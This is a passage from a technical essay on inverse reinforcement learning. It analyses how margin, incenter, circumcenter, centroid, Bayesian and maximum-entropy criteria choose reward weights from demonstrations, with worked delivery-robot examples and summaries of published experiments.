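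Maximum margin planning is fast because each update needs only a standard shortest-path search. It also avoids a numerical problem that caused large jumps in the maximum-entropy training loss when rewards came close to zero. The study's method combines the two approaches by using random choices for a limited number of steps and the best route after that. It is equivalent to maximum margin planning when the number of random steps is zero and to maximum entropy when the number is unlimited. Ten random steps gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy.

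## Which weights a margin criterion prefers

Arora and Doshi write that maximum-margin methods introduce a bias into the learned reward. For linear rewards, this bias can be worked out exactly. The simplest case is Abbeel and Ng's max-margin criterion with a fixed list of alternatives and no slack. Among weights of length at most 1, it selects those that make the smallest gap as large as possible. The choice depends partly on things that have little to do with the demonstrator, such as how different the alternatives are and, in some cases, the units of the features.

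### The point nearest the origin

In Abbeel and Ng's method, the margin is the distance from the demonstrator's feature expectations to the nearest mixture of the listed policies. This fact is more useful when stated with difference vectors. Let h be the point nearest the origin in the convex hull of the difference vectors. If h is not the origin, the best weights point in the direction of h, and the margin is ‖h‖. No weights w of length 1 can do better, because w·h is a weighted average of the gaps, so the smallest gap is at most w·h, which is at most ‖h‖. The weights h/‖h‖ reach this limit. For any difference vector d, the segment from h to d stays inside the hull, so moving from h toward d cannot bring us closer to the origin. Therefore h·(d − h) ≥ 0, or h·d ≥ ‖h‖², and every gap under the weights h/‖h‖ is at least ‖h‖.

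Finding h is the dual problem of finding w. Ramdas and Peña derive the same equality from the minimax theorem in *Towards A Deeper Geometric, Analytic and Algorithmic Understanding of Margins* (2014). For the delivery robot, the hull is the segment from (−1, 2) to (4, −2). The point on it nearest the origin is (24/41, 30/41), about (0.59, 0.73), so the maximum-margin weights point in the direction (4, 5) and the margin is 0.94. If the hull contains the origin, as it does on the square with the extra (5, 5) route, no weights have a positive margin.

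### Only the closest competitors count

The average of the gaps, weighted by the shares that produce h, equals the margin. No gap is smaller than the margin, so every alternative with a positive share has a gap equal to the margin. These are the tight comparisons, and the chosen weights are a weighted sum of their difference vectors. For the delivery robot, A's share is 68% and B's is 32%.

The other alternatives do not affect the weights. If the list also included a poor route with feature expectations (1, 1), its difference vector would be (3, 3), and E would beat it by 4.2, far more than the margin of 0.94. The weights would stay at (4, 5), even if the route were a hundred times worse. With k features, at most k tight comparisons are enough to produce h. In a problem with 15 features, like Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, 15 alternatives can therefore determine every weight, even if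 the list contains thousands.

The weights therefore depend on whether the list includes the closest competitors. In the first round of the projection method, comparing E with A alone and with B alone gave weights with opposite signs on both features. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm picks its first policy at random, so two runs on the same demonstrations can compare the demonstrator with different alternatives.

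### The same consistent set can give different weights

Suppose that route B had feature expectations (2, 5) instead of (0, 6). Its difference vector would be half as long, (2, −1) instead of (4, −2), but would point the same way. The condition 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0 allows the same weights as 4w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 0, so the consistent set would be the same wedge, but the margin criterion would choose different weights from it.

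| Route B | Difference vector | Chosen direction | Angle to A's edge of the wedge | Angle to B's edge | Choice on the second square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 6) | (4, −2) | (4, 5) | 24.8° | 12.1° | cautious route |
| (2, 5) | (2, −1) | (1, 1) | 18.4° | 18.4° | tie |
| (3, 4.5) | (1, −0.5) | (5, 4) | 12.1° | 24.8° | fast route |

The angles explain the shift. For w of length 1, the gap over an alternative is the length of its difference vector times the sine of the angle between w and the edge where the two routes tie. Both gaps must equal the margin, so the shorter vector needs the larger angle. The criterion therefore stays farther from the edges set by alternatives that resemble the demonstration. (Halving B's difference vector has the same effect as doubling B's loss in maximum margin planning.)

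This is sensible if the errors in all the difference vectors are about the same size, because an error of 0.5 turns a short vector more than a long one. An error in the estimate of the demonstrator's feature expectations meets this condition, since it shifts every difference vector by the same amount. But a vector's length can also reflect an arbitrary choice of alternatives. A policy that flips a coin between E and B has feature expectations (2, 5), and adding it to the original list moves the weights to (1, 1). Adding one that takes B on a quarter of its runs moves them to (5, 4), although neither policy involves any decision that B didn't already represent.

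### The incenter

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues remove the effect of length by scaling every difference vector to length 1. The result is the incenter, the direction in the consistent set that makes the largest angle with the set's boundary. It solves

maximize r subject to w·d ≥ r‖d‖ for every alternative, and ‖w‖ = 1,

where r is the sine of that angle. The requirement that w have length exactly 1 makes this problem non-convex. If the consistent set has an interior, though, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues show that the following convex problem gives the same direction:

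minimize ‖w‖ subject to w·d ≥ ‖d‖ for every alternative.

For the delivery robot, this requires a gap of at least √5 ≈ 2.24 over A and √20 ≈ 4.47 over B. The smallest weights that meet both requirements are (2.24, 2.24), in the direction (1, 1). Moving B to (2, 5) halves both sides of its constraint, so the weights stay the same. Adding the policy that flips a coin does not change them either. The incenter depends only on the consistent set, so adding or moving an alternative has no effect if that set stays the same.

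Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues describe the incenter as the choice most robust to changes in the data, meaning the scaled difference vectors. Here, the incenter keeps E optimal as long as neither difference vector is off by more than 32% of its length in any direction. The weights (4, 5) tolerate 42% for A but only 21% for B. In absolute terms, however, the weights (4, 5) are more robust, since they tolerate an error of 0.94 in either vector, while the incenter tolerates only 0.71 in A's. So the incenter is safer if errors grow in proportion to the difference between two policies, and the ordinary margin is safer if they don't.

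Maximum margin planning without slack would also return the incenter if each alternative's loss were the length of its difference vector. However, this length isn't a sum over the steps of a path, so a planner can't find the worst alternative by adding a bonus to each step's reward. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues' program has one constraint per alternative, which is practical when the list of alternatives is short.

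Scaling the difference vectors also makes the answer depend on the units of the features, because units affect angles. Suppose the designer records distance from pedestrians in units half as large, which doubles every distance value. The difference vectors become (−1, 4) and (4, −4). Converted back to the original units, the incenter moves from (1, 1) to about (1, 1.13), and the robot now takes the cautious route on the second square instead of being indifferent. Other units could put the incenter anywhere between (5, 4) and (4, 5), whereas the ordinary margin criterion gives (4, 5) regardless of the units.

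### Features that never vary

Because the chosen weights are a sum of difference vectors, a feature that has the same value under the demonstration and every alternative gets a weight of zero. Suppose a third feature counts how often the robot crosses a cycle lane. None of the three routes crosses one, so the third entry of both difference vectors is zero. The weights (4, 5, −50) and (4, 5, 0) both make E optimal, but for a weight vector of fixed length, a nonzero third weight reduces the margin. For example, setting it to −0.6 in a vector of length 1 leaves a length of only 0.8 for the other two, and the margin falls from 0.94 to 0.75. Ramdas and Peña make the general point that searching in directions perpendicular to all the vectors is futile.

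The operator may care about cycle lanes more than anything else, which could be why none of the routes considered crosses one. On another square, where a faster route does cross a cycle lane, a robot with these weights would take that route. The comparisons contain no evidence about how much the operator cares about cycle lanes, so the zero weight does not show indifference.

A combination of features that never varies also gets zero weight. In the driving experiment, the five position features always had the same total, so their weights had to add up to zero. Maximum margin planning has this property too, even with slack. It starts from w = 0, and each update shrinks w and adds a multiple of a difference vector, so the weight on a feature that never varies stays at zero.

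Adding an alternative that does cross the cycle lane helps only partly. Suppose the operator also passed over a route with feature expectations (4.5, 4.5, 1). All three comparisons are then tight, and the smallest weights that give E a gap of 1 over each alternative are (0.67, 0.83, −1.75). With these weights, crossing the lane lowers the reward as much as losing about 2.1 units of distance from pedestrians. The criterion makes this penalty just large enough for E to win by the margin. The penalty is far too small for an operator who would never cross, since the robot would still cross to save three units of time.

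If the designer penalizes the weights' distance from a prior guess, as maximum margin planning allows, a feature that never varies keeps its guessed weight instead of getting zero. That weight still comes from the designer, not the demonstrations.

### When the norm matters

The limit on the size of w has so far used the Euclidean norm, which is one way of measuring a vector's size. With two features and two independent tight comparisons, the choice of norm doesn't affect the direction of w. The two gaps must be equal, so −w₁ + 2w₂ = 4w₁ − 2w₂, which fixes the direction as (4, 5), and the limit determines only the length. In general, k independent tight comparisons fix the direction of k weights. If a feature's units change, its weight rescales to compensate, and the reward stays the same as long as the same comparisons remain tight.

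When fewer comparisons are tight, the norm determines whatever they leave open about the weights. If A is the only alternative, the Euclidean limit gives weights in the direction of its difference vector, (−1, 2). Doubling the numbers for distance again changes the difference vector, and so the direction of the weights, to (−1, 4). One original unit of distance equals two new ones, so in the original units the direction is (−1, 8). The weight on distance has quadrupled relative to the weight on time because the factor of two applies twice, once in the difference vector and once in the conversion back.

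This can reverse a decision. Suppose the robot can choose between E and a route with feature expectations (8, 5), which is better on both features. Under (−1, 2), E wins by 4 to 2 because the weights penalize saving time. Under (−1, 8), the other route wins by 32 to 28.

Two other limits are common. An L1 limit bounds the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and a maximum-entry limit bounds each weight separately. The table gives the direction each limit selects, in the original units.

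| Limit on the weights | Only A | Only A, numbers for distance doubled | A and B, either units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (−1, 2) | (−1, 8) | (4, 5) |
| L1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, 5) |
| Maximum entry | (−1, 1) | (−1, 2) | (4, 5) |

Against a single alternative, the L1 limit puts all the weight on the feature with the largest absolute difference. Tripling the time values would change A's difference vector to (−3, 2) and switch the L1 choice from rewarding only distance to penalizing only saved time. The maximum-entry limit gives every feature with a nonzero difference a weight of equal size, each with the sign of its difference.

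Each limit on w corresponds to a distance measure in the dual problem. Mangasarian (1997) uses this relation to separate two sets of points under any norm. If one norm measures the distance from a point to the plane, its dual norm measures the weights. A Euclidean limit goes with Euclidean distance, an L1 limit with the largest difference in any single feature, and a maximum-entry limit with the sum of the absolute differences. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* describes the same relation from the learner's side. With Abbeel and Ng's Euclidean limit, the learner minimizes the Euclidean distance between feature expectations. With Syed and Schapire's non-negative weights that add up to 1, it minimizes its worst shortfall on any one feature.

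The norms also differ in how they divide weight between features that always change together. Suppose the designer replaces distance from pedestrians with two features, distance from adults and distance from children, and the two are equal on all three routes. Only the sum of their weights affects the gaps. The Euclidean limit splits that sum evenly and gives (8, 5, 5). Under the L1 limit every split has the same margin, including (4, 5, 0), which gives distance from children no weight. The maximum-entry limit allows any split in which each feature gets at least 20% of the total. The operator's behavior supports all of these splits equally well, though the even one looks the most reasonable.

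A designer can have good reasons to prefer one norm. Komanduru and Honorio choose L1 partly because it promotes rewards that are zero in most states, which makes sense if the demonstrator has a few specific goals. Sometimes the choice is mostly for convenience. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, but implement their algorithm with the Euclidean limit. Their performance guarantee still holds because weights that satisfy the first limit also satisfy the second, but the choice of limit can change which reward the algorithm selects in a given round.

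### Training algorithms with a built-in norm

A learner may also end up with a maximum-margin solution without limiting w if it trains the weights by gradient descent on a logistic loss, which decreases as the gaps grow, but with diminishing returns. If some weights make every gap positive, the length of w grows without bound and its direction approaches the Euclidean maximum-margin direction. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), the shortfall in the margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. At that rate, going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the shortfall.

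*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, instead maximizes the margin under a maximum-entry limit. With A as the only alternative, gradient descent would head toward (−1, 2) and Adam toward (−1, 1). This result leaves out the small constant that practical versions of Adam add to avoid dividing by zero. With a fixed positive constant, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent and approaches the Euclidean solution, but only after the gradients have become tiny compared with the constant. *Watch Your Step* (2026) finds that Adam's preference also depends on how the learning rate changes during training. All these results concern classification in general, but they apply directly to a linear reward trained on difference vectors. When the comparisons don't determine the direction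 of the weights, the choice of optimizer or learning-rate schedule can therefore affect the learned reward, even though neither is meant as an assumption about the demonstrator.

### Tests with changed features

Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, tested how much changes to the features matter in practice. They used 10 × 10 grids with five features and random true weights, and gave each learner ten trajectories of 100 steps. They compared Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method with their own, which adjusts the weights until the resulting policy chooses the same actions as the demonstrator. One version of their method uses natural gradients, which measure a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the weights. In theory, with very small steps, this makes the sequence of policies independent of the features'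 units.

Neu and Szepesvári tested the learner under three conditions. In the first, the learner had the same features that defined the true reward. In the second, a random matrix mixed and rescaled the features, but some weights on the new features still gave exactly the true reward. In the third, they added random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum, so generally no weights gave the true reward exactly. The table shows the average error, measured as the squared difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's action probabilities, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

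| Features | Natural gradients | Plain gradients | Max-margin method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.005 (0.001) | 0.001 (0.007) | 0.047 (0.148) |
| Mixed and rescaled | 0 (0) | 0.026 (0.024) | 0.070 (0.023) |
| With noise | 0.016 (0.017) | 0.138 (0.343) | 0.247 (0.301) |

When the features were mixed and rescaled, the max-margin method's average error rose by about half, from 0.047 to 0.070. Neu and Szepesvári conclude that the method suffers badly from this change, but the averages are weak support for that, because error in the original condition varied so much between runs that the increase could be chance. There is clearer evidence that the max-margin method did worse than natural gradients in every condition, even though Neu and Szepesvári counted only its best policy from the first 100 rounds. However, the error measure favors their natural-gradient approach because it is close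 to what that approach minimizes. Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method is designed to match feature expectations, which a policy can do while choosing different actions from the demonstrator's.

A change of units probably affects the max-margin method partly through its early rounds. Five independent tight comparisons would fix the direction of five weights, but the method starts with a single alternative, so the norm determines most of the direction at first. The resulting weights then determine which policies join the list. The experiments did not isolate this effect.

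Neu and Szepesvári also argue that Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee depends on the scale of the features. Suppose the demonstrator's feature expectations are (0, 1) and the learner's are (−0.01, 1), a distance of only 0.01. If both features matter equally, the learner gets 99% of the demonstrator's value. If the first feature matters a thousand times as much, the learner's value is −9 times the demonstrator's. The theorem still holds in the second case, because it limits the absolute shortfall for true weights of bounded size. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are about (0.999, 0.001) and the shortfall is still about 0.01, but that is about ten times the demonstrator's own value of 0.001. To know whether a given ε is small enough, the designer needs a rough idea of how large the true weights are in the learner's units.

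## Other ways to choose one weight vector from the same set

A margin criterion maximizes the smallest gap, but a designer may prefer another criterion. The incenter is the direction farthest from the boundary of the consistent set, while the circumcenter minimizes the largest possible error. The centroid is the average over the whole set. Maximum entropy fits the weights to how often each behavior occurs, without assuming that the demonstrator always acts optimally.

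### Where the rules disagree

With two features, the consistent set is a wedge, and the incenter, the circumcenter and the average direction all lie in the middle of it. With three features they can differ. Suppose the delivery robot's features are the share of deliveries it completes, the energy it saves and the noise it avoids. Only the direction of the weights matters, so we can fix the weight on completed deliveries at 1,000 and let x and y be the weights on saving energy and avoiding noise. The operator rejects three alternatives:

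- a plan that uses one more unit of energy, so x ≥ 0;
- a plan that makes one more unit of noise, so y ≥ 0;
- a plan that saves 4 units of energy and 3 of noise but fails on another 1.2% of deliveries, so 4x + 3y ≤ 12.

The weights that satisfy all three conditions form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). The triangle is a flat cross-section of a narrow cone, so the distance between two points is nearly proportional to the angle between the weight vectors they represent.

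| Rule | Weights (energy, noise) | Distance to nearest side | Distance to farthest corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incenter | (1, 1) | 1 | 3.16 |
| Centroid | (1, 1.33) | 0.8 | 2.85 |
| Circumcenter | (1.5, 2) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary margin | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.3 | 2.92 |

The incenter is the center of the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, and the circumcenter is the center of the smallest circle that covers it. Here the circumcenter lies on the triangle's longest side, so a robot with those weights would score the operator's plan and the one that fails more often equally. The ordinary margin criterion selects a point close to the same side because the third difference vector is about five times as long as the other two.

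Now suppose the robot can save either one unit of energy or 0.9 units of noise. The incenter and the ordinary margin favor saving energy, while the centroid and the circumcenter favor avoiding noise, as do 55% of the weights in the triangle. A change of units can reverse the incenter's answer. If the designer doubles all the noise values, it moves to about (0.70, 1.39) in the original units and now favors avoiding noise. The centroid of the triangle doesn't move. (Neither does the circumcenter, but only because this triangle has a right angle.)

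Chan and colleagues report that the most common rule in classical inverse optimization is to pick the consistent vector nearest to a prior estimate. With an estimate of (4, 4), this rule gives about (1.44, 2.08), which again lies on the longest side and gives a tie. If the estimate is inside the triangle, the rule returns it unchanged, so the demonstrations affect the result only when the estimate is inconsistent with them.

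### The circumcenter and the worst case

The argument for the circumcenter is about decisions in new situations. Suppose the true weights w* and the learned weights w both have length 1 and the angle α between them is at most 90 degrees. If the robot picks option p over option q, although q is better under w*, its loss is w*·v, where v is q's features minus p's. Since the robot preferred p, w·v is at most zero, and only the part of w* perpendicular to w can add to the loss. That part has length sin α, so the loss is at most ‖v‖ sin α.

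The worst-case loss is therefore smallest for the weights whose largest angle to any consistent vector is smallest. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues credit this guarantee to Besbes and colleagues (2023). In the triangle, the limit on the loss is about 21% lower for the circumcenter than for the incenter. But the robot's loss reaches that limit only if the true weights are at the farthest corner and the two options differ in exactly the direction that makes the loss largest.

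*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) generalizes the idea to other ways of measuring the loss. The error from choosing an arbitrary reward that fits the data can be as large as the set's diameter, which is 5 for the triangle. The error from the central choice is at most the radius, 2.5. For some measures, the central choice lies outside the set of rewards that fit the data. In one example it is the zero reward, which is useless for planning.

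The circumcenter is also hard to compute. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues prove that even finding the consistent vector farthest from a given w is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm is fast in every case. The farthest vector is always at a corner, and a set can have far more corners than faces. For example, a cube in 20 dimensions has 40 faces and over a million corners. By contrast, computing the incenter requires only one constraint per alternative.

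The learner can't compute the loss above because it scores the robot's choices with the true weights, which are unknown. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues point out that the learner can compute the loss from the demonstrations if the learned weights score the demonstrator's choices instead. This version is also convex in the learned weights. Maximum margin planning minimizes a loss of this kind with a margin added.

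### The incenter experiments

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues compared seven selection rules on simulated decisions. A simulated expert made each decision by choosing the lowest-cost subset of six items that met four random requirements. They drew ten true cost vectors at random, with entries between 0 and 1, and generated 100 noise-free decisions for training and 100 for testing from each vector. They measured the distance between the selected and true cost vectors, the difference between predicted and actual decisions, and the extra cost of the predicted decisions.

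| Rule | Among the most accurate | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Any consistent vector | no | 69 |
| Incenter | yes | 98 |
| Cutting-plane method | no | 206 |
| Fitting the predicted decisions directly | no | 236 |
| Ellipsoidal incenter | yes | 915 |
| Circumcenter | no | 1,323 |
| Ellipsoidal circumcenter | yes | 1,345 |

The ellipsoidal versions replace the circular cone inside or around the consistent set with one that can stretch to match the set's shape. The three best rules performed about equally well on all three measures. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues suggest this is because all three rules are designed to find a vector well inside the set, whereas the ordinary circumcenter can lie on the boundary, as it does in the triangle.

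This is good evidence for choosing an interior vector over an arbitrary one, and for using the incenter when computation is limited. It tells us less about the circumcenter, because the circumcenter's guarantee concerns the worst case and the experiment reported averages and percentiles. The experiment also left out the centroid. In a flat triangle, the largest ellipse that fits inside and the smallest ellipse that covers it are both centered on the centroid, so the centroid might well have performed about as well as the leading choices.

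A second experiment added noise to a problem with ten items, eight requirements and true costs between −1 and 1. Before each training decision, the researchers added random errors to the costs with a standard deviation of 0.05, about a tenth of a typical cost. They tested on decisions without noise. Usually no single cost vector fits such noisy data, which leaves the circumcenter undefined, so they left it out and added slack to the incenter program. This program and its ellipsoidal version were more accurate than the three other methods. One of those three penalizes inconsistency but requires no margin, and it took almost the same computing time (230 seconds against 241). The comparison suggests that a margin helps even when the data are noisy, though the two methods also differ in how they exclude zero weights.

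### Averaging over the set

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), start with a prior distribution over rewards and treat each demonstrated action as evidence. They assume that the demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(αQ(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the value of taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and α measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over rewards. If the prior is uniform and α is very large, the posterior is uniform over the consistent set, and its mean is the set's centroid.

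The posterior mean minimizes the expected squared error of the reward. The policy that is optimal for the mean weights also earns the most on average over the posterior, because the value of a policy is w·μ(π), so its average is (average w)·μ(π). This is true in a new environment too, since only μ changes. The argument depends on the prior and on the scale of the weights, because longer vectors count for more in the average.

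Ramachandran and Amir also state, without giving a proof, that Ng and Russell's linear program returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known. The logarithm of this prior is a constant minus a multiple of ‖R‖₁, which corresponds to the program's penalty. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean because the posterior often has several peaks, and the highest one may not be representative.

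Ramachandran and Amir compared the posterior mean with Ng and Russell's program on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from a normal distribution. They simulated one demonstrator that learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the optimal policy, and another that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. They report that the posterior mean was substantially closer to the true reward and led to a substantially better policy.

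The comparison favored the Bayesian method in several ways. Both demonstrators were deliberately imperfect, which violates the linear program's assumptions but not the Bayesian model's. The true rewards were mostly nonzero, while the program's penalty favors zeros. The distance measure also depends on the overall scale of the reward, which demonstrations from an optimal policy cannot determine. So the results don't show how much of the improvement came from averaging.

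Another problem is that the posterior as printed leaves out the factor that makes each state's action probabilities add up to 1, although this factor depends on the reward. Without it, adding the same amount to every state's reward makes the reward function more probable, even though it explains the behavior no better.

### Margin against centroid in classification

Classification offers a cleaner comparison. *Bayes Point Machines* (Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell, 2001) studies classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. The weights that classify every training example correctly form a cone, like the consistent set. A support vector machine picks the maximum-margin weights from this cone, and a Bayes point machine approximates the cone's centroid. To estimate the centroid, Herbrich and colleagues simulate a billiard ball bouncing inside the cone and average its path. For large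 datasets, they average the solutions that a simple algorithm finds when it is given the examples in different orders.

They cite calculations for random examples in which the centroid's error rate approaches 0.44/ζ and the support vector machine's approaches 0.50/ζ, where ζ is the number of examples per weight. With 100 examples per weight, these rates are 0.44% and 0.50%. In their own tests on artificial and real data, the centroid consistently did better when both methods classified all the training examples correctly, but its advantage shrank when they allowed training errors.

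The difference is partly due to the shape of the set. Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell, in *Robust Bayes Point Machines*, note that a support vector machine finds the center of the largest sphere inside the set, and they argue that the centroid may be better when the set is elongated. If the triangle's top corner were at (0, 30) instead of (0, 4), the incenter would be at about (1.4, 1.4), although 91% of the triangle has a larger weight on noise. The centroid would be at (1, 10).

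This supports using the centroid to choose reward weights only if the new decisions resemble the demonstrated ones. In the classification tests, new examples came from the same source as the training examples. A robot in a new environment may face trade-offs that the demonstrations barely covered, and its choices then depend largely on the prior.

### What a uniform prior assumes

A prior that is uniform over weights can be far from uniform over behavior. In the original example with routes A, E and B, suppose each of the two weights is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Before any demonstration, this prior gives E a 12.5% chance of being the best route, A 41% and B 46%.

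In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider this a bias and propose priors without it. Their priors limit the value of each state under optimal behavior and how much worse each action can be than the best one, whereas the usual prior limits the rewards themselves. Under their priors, if the demonstrator is optimal, every policy that picks one fixed action per state gets the same total weight.

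Whether this is more neutral is debatable. In a large grid, most such policies wander aimlessly, and the new prior gives each of them the same probability as a policy that heads for a goal. Lazzati and Metelli also note that the equal weighting may not hold in a different environment.

The practical advantage is that the centroid has a simple formula. With a separate reward for every state–action pair and an optimal demonstrator, it is, apart from scale:

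- 1 for the demonstrated action in each state the demonstrator visits;
- 0 for the other actions in those states;
- 1/A for every action in an unvisited state, where A is the number of actions.

If the demonstrator randomizes as maximum-entropy methods assume, the centroid is the log-probability of each action. A learner can estimate these quantities without knowing how the environment works. If a demonstrator visits 100 states and the least visited one appears in 10% of trajectories, about 76 trajectories are enough for a 95% chance of recovering the first formula exactly.

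This reward gives the learner points for repeating the demonstrator's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tried it on 10 × 10 grids where the arrow actions worked in reverse in the new environment. The resulting policy tried to repeat the demonstrated actions in the demonstrated cells, much as a policy designed to mimic the demonstrator would. This may be the safest option when a designer knows nothing about the reward, but it doesn't explain why the demonstrator went where it did. Without shared features, the learner can't infer anything about one street from what the operator does on another.

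### Maximum entropy learns from mistakes

Margin methods treat a demonstrator's mistakes as violations to tolerate. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that maximum margin planning has trouble when no single policy is much better than all the others, which often happens with noisy data. Its method considers every probability distribution over paths whose average features match the demonstrator's and picks the one with the highest entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond the match. If each action has only one possible outcome, this gives each path a probability proportional to e^(w·φ), where w is the weight vector and φ is the total of each feature along the path. The weights that produce the match also make the demonstrations most likely.

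If actions have random outcomes, this version favors actions with uncertain and possibly risky results. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that counting only the randomness in the demonstrator's own choices fixes this. The modeled demonstrator then maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomizing. They note that this approach has scaled to images and continuous control, while Bayesian methods have remained limited to fairly simple environments.

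For the delivery robot, we can find the maximum-entropy weights by hand. The gap over each route must equal the logarithm of how many times more often the operator takes E than that route. The table shows the result for three records of 100 runs, along with the choice between the fast route (6, 2) and the cautious route (2, 6) on the second square.

| Runs on E, A and B | Gap over A | Gap over B | Weights (time, distance) | Choice on the second square |
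|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 10, 10 | 2.08 | 2.08 | (1.39, 1.73) | cautious |
| 70, 25, 5 | 1.03 | 2.64 | (1.22, 1.13) | fast |
| 70, 5, 25 | 2.64 | 1.03 | (1.22, 1.93) | cautious |

In the first row, the two mistakes are equally common, so the gaps are equal and the weights point in the maximum-margin direction, (4, 5). In the second row, the operator often takes A by mistake, which suggests that A is nearly as good as E. A margin method given only that E is best would return (4, 5) for all three records. Maximum entropy uses more of the data, but it relies on the assumption that worse mistakes are rarer.

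The result also depends on how many versions of each route the model counts. Suppose route B has ten variants with identical features, and the operator's 10 runs on B are spread across them. The operator then chooses each variant less often, so the gap over B rises to 4.38. The weights for the first row become (2.15, 2.12), and the robot switches to the fast route. Adding copies of an alternative does not change the maximum-margin weights.

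Habits and gaps in knowledge cause a different problem, because they can make mistakes common even when those mistakes are not close to optimal. Kim and colleagues study this case using an idea related to reward centroids. They assume an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal and keep only the rewards that respect every limit. From these they pick the reward with the largest gap between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy known to be much worse. This objective is linear, so at least one corner of the set always attains the maximum. The method is closer to Ng and Russell's program than to any of the centers, although Kim and colleagues also describe extra constraints that keep the solution away from parts of the boundary.

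Kim and colleagues tested their method on 20 × 20 grids with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible value under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 for their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 for maximum entropy. In another test, a small language model learned from five demonstrators, each competent with one tool, to score sequences of arithmetic tool calls. The reward learned with their method rated the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy. A reward that ignored the answers would score 50%.

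These results show how badly maximum entropy can do when demonstrators make systematic mistakes. But both experiments used demonstrators designed to make such mistakes, and Kim and colleagues' method needs limits on how far demonstrators fall short, which a designer may not know.

### When maximum likelihood finds the margin solution

Maximum entropy and the margin criterion lead to the same direction if the demonstrator never makes a mistake. Suppose the operator takes route E on every run. The probability of E under weights w is

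1 / (1 + e^(−gap over A) + e^(−gap over B)).

If both gaps are positive, doubling w increases this probability, so no finite w maximizes it. As w grows, the exponential with the smallest gap dominates the sum. For very long w, the best direction is therefore the one that maximizes the smallest gap, which is the maximum-margin direction.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove the result about gradient descent and the logistic loss from the previous section. If some weights classify every example correctly and the fixed step size is small enough, the weights follow

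w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector with a margin of at least 1, t is the number of steps, and ρ(t) grows too slowly to affect the final direction. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the examples, and the weight on an example shrinks exponentially as its gap grows. Eventually only the examples with the smallest gaps contribute, just as only tight comparisons determine the maximum-margin weights. The result also covers problems with more than two classes. If we treat each path as a class, the same reasoning applies to maximum entropy with finitely many paths, provided some weights make every demonstrated path strictly better than its alternatives.

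Convergence is slow in the delivery robot example. If the robot's weights start at zero and the step size is 0.1, the weights after one step are (0.1, 0), under which A is better than E. The ratio of the weight on distance to the weight on time is about 1.20 after a thousand steps and 1.23 after a million, approaching 1.25. The loss shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/t, so a learner that stops when the loss looks small may still be some way from the maximum-margin direction.

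The link to the margin fails in several common situations, and one mistaken run can be enough. If the operator takes A once and B once in a thousand runs, the most likely weights are finite and depend on how often each mistake occurs. A tie has a similar effect because no weights can then make the demonstrated path strictly best.

Regularization, a penalty on the size of the weights, also stops them from growing without limit. Soudry and colleagues note that a fixed penalty generally doesn't give the maximum-margin direction, although the solution approaches it as the penalty goes to zero. The direction also depends on the training algorithm. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, leads to the maximum margin under an L1 limit if its steps are small enough, while Adam, as described earlier, is biased toward a different norm.

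The argument also requires finitely many paths, each with a score that is linear in w. In an environment with random outcomes, the causal version of maximum entropy computes its action probabilities from values that are not linear in w, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. With infinitely many paths, the gaps may come arbitrarily close to zero, so there may be no positive margin to maximize.

Even when the link holds, maximum likelihood leads to the plain margin, which requires the same gap over every path, rather than the loss-based margin of maximum margin planning.

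## Does a large margin find the reward the demonstrator meant?

Whether learned weights match the intended reward depends on the measure. A designer who knew the true weights could measure the angle between them and the learned ones. They could also measure regret, which is the value lost under the true weights when the robot follows a policy that is optimal for the learned weights. Regret can be zero in the environment of the demonstrations but large in a new one. Another test is whether the learned and true weights rank policies in the same order. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) notes that the whole ranking can matter because reinforcement learning algorithms do not always reach the best policy.

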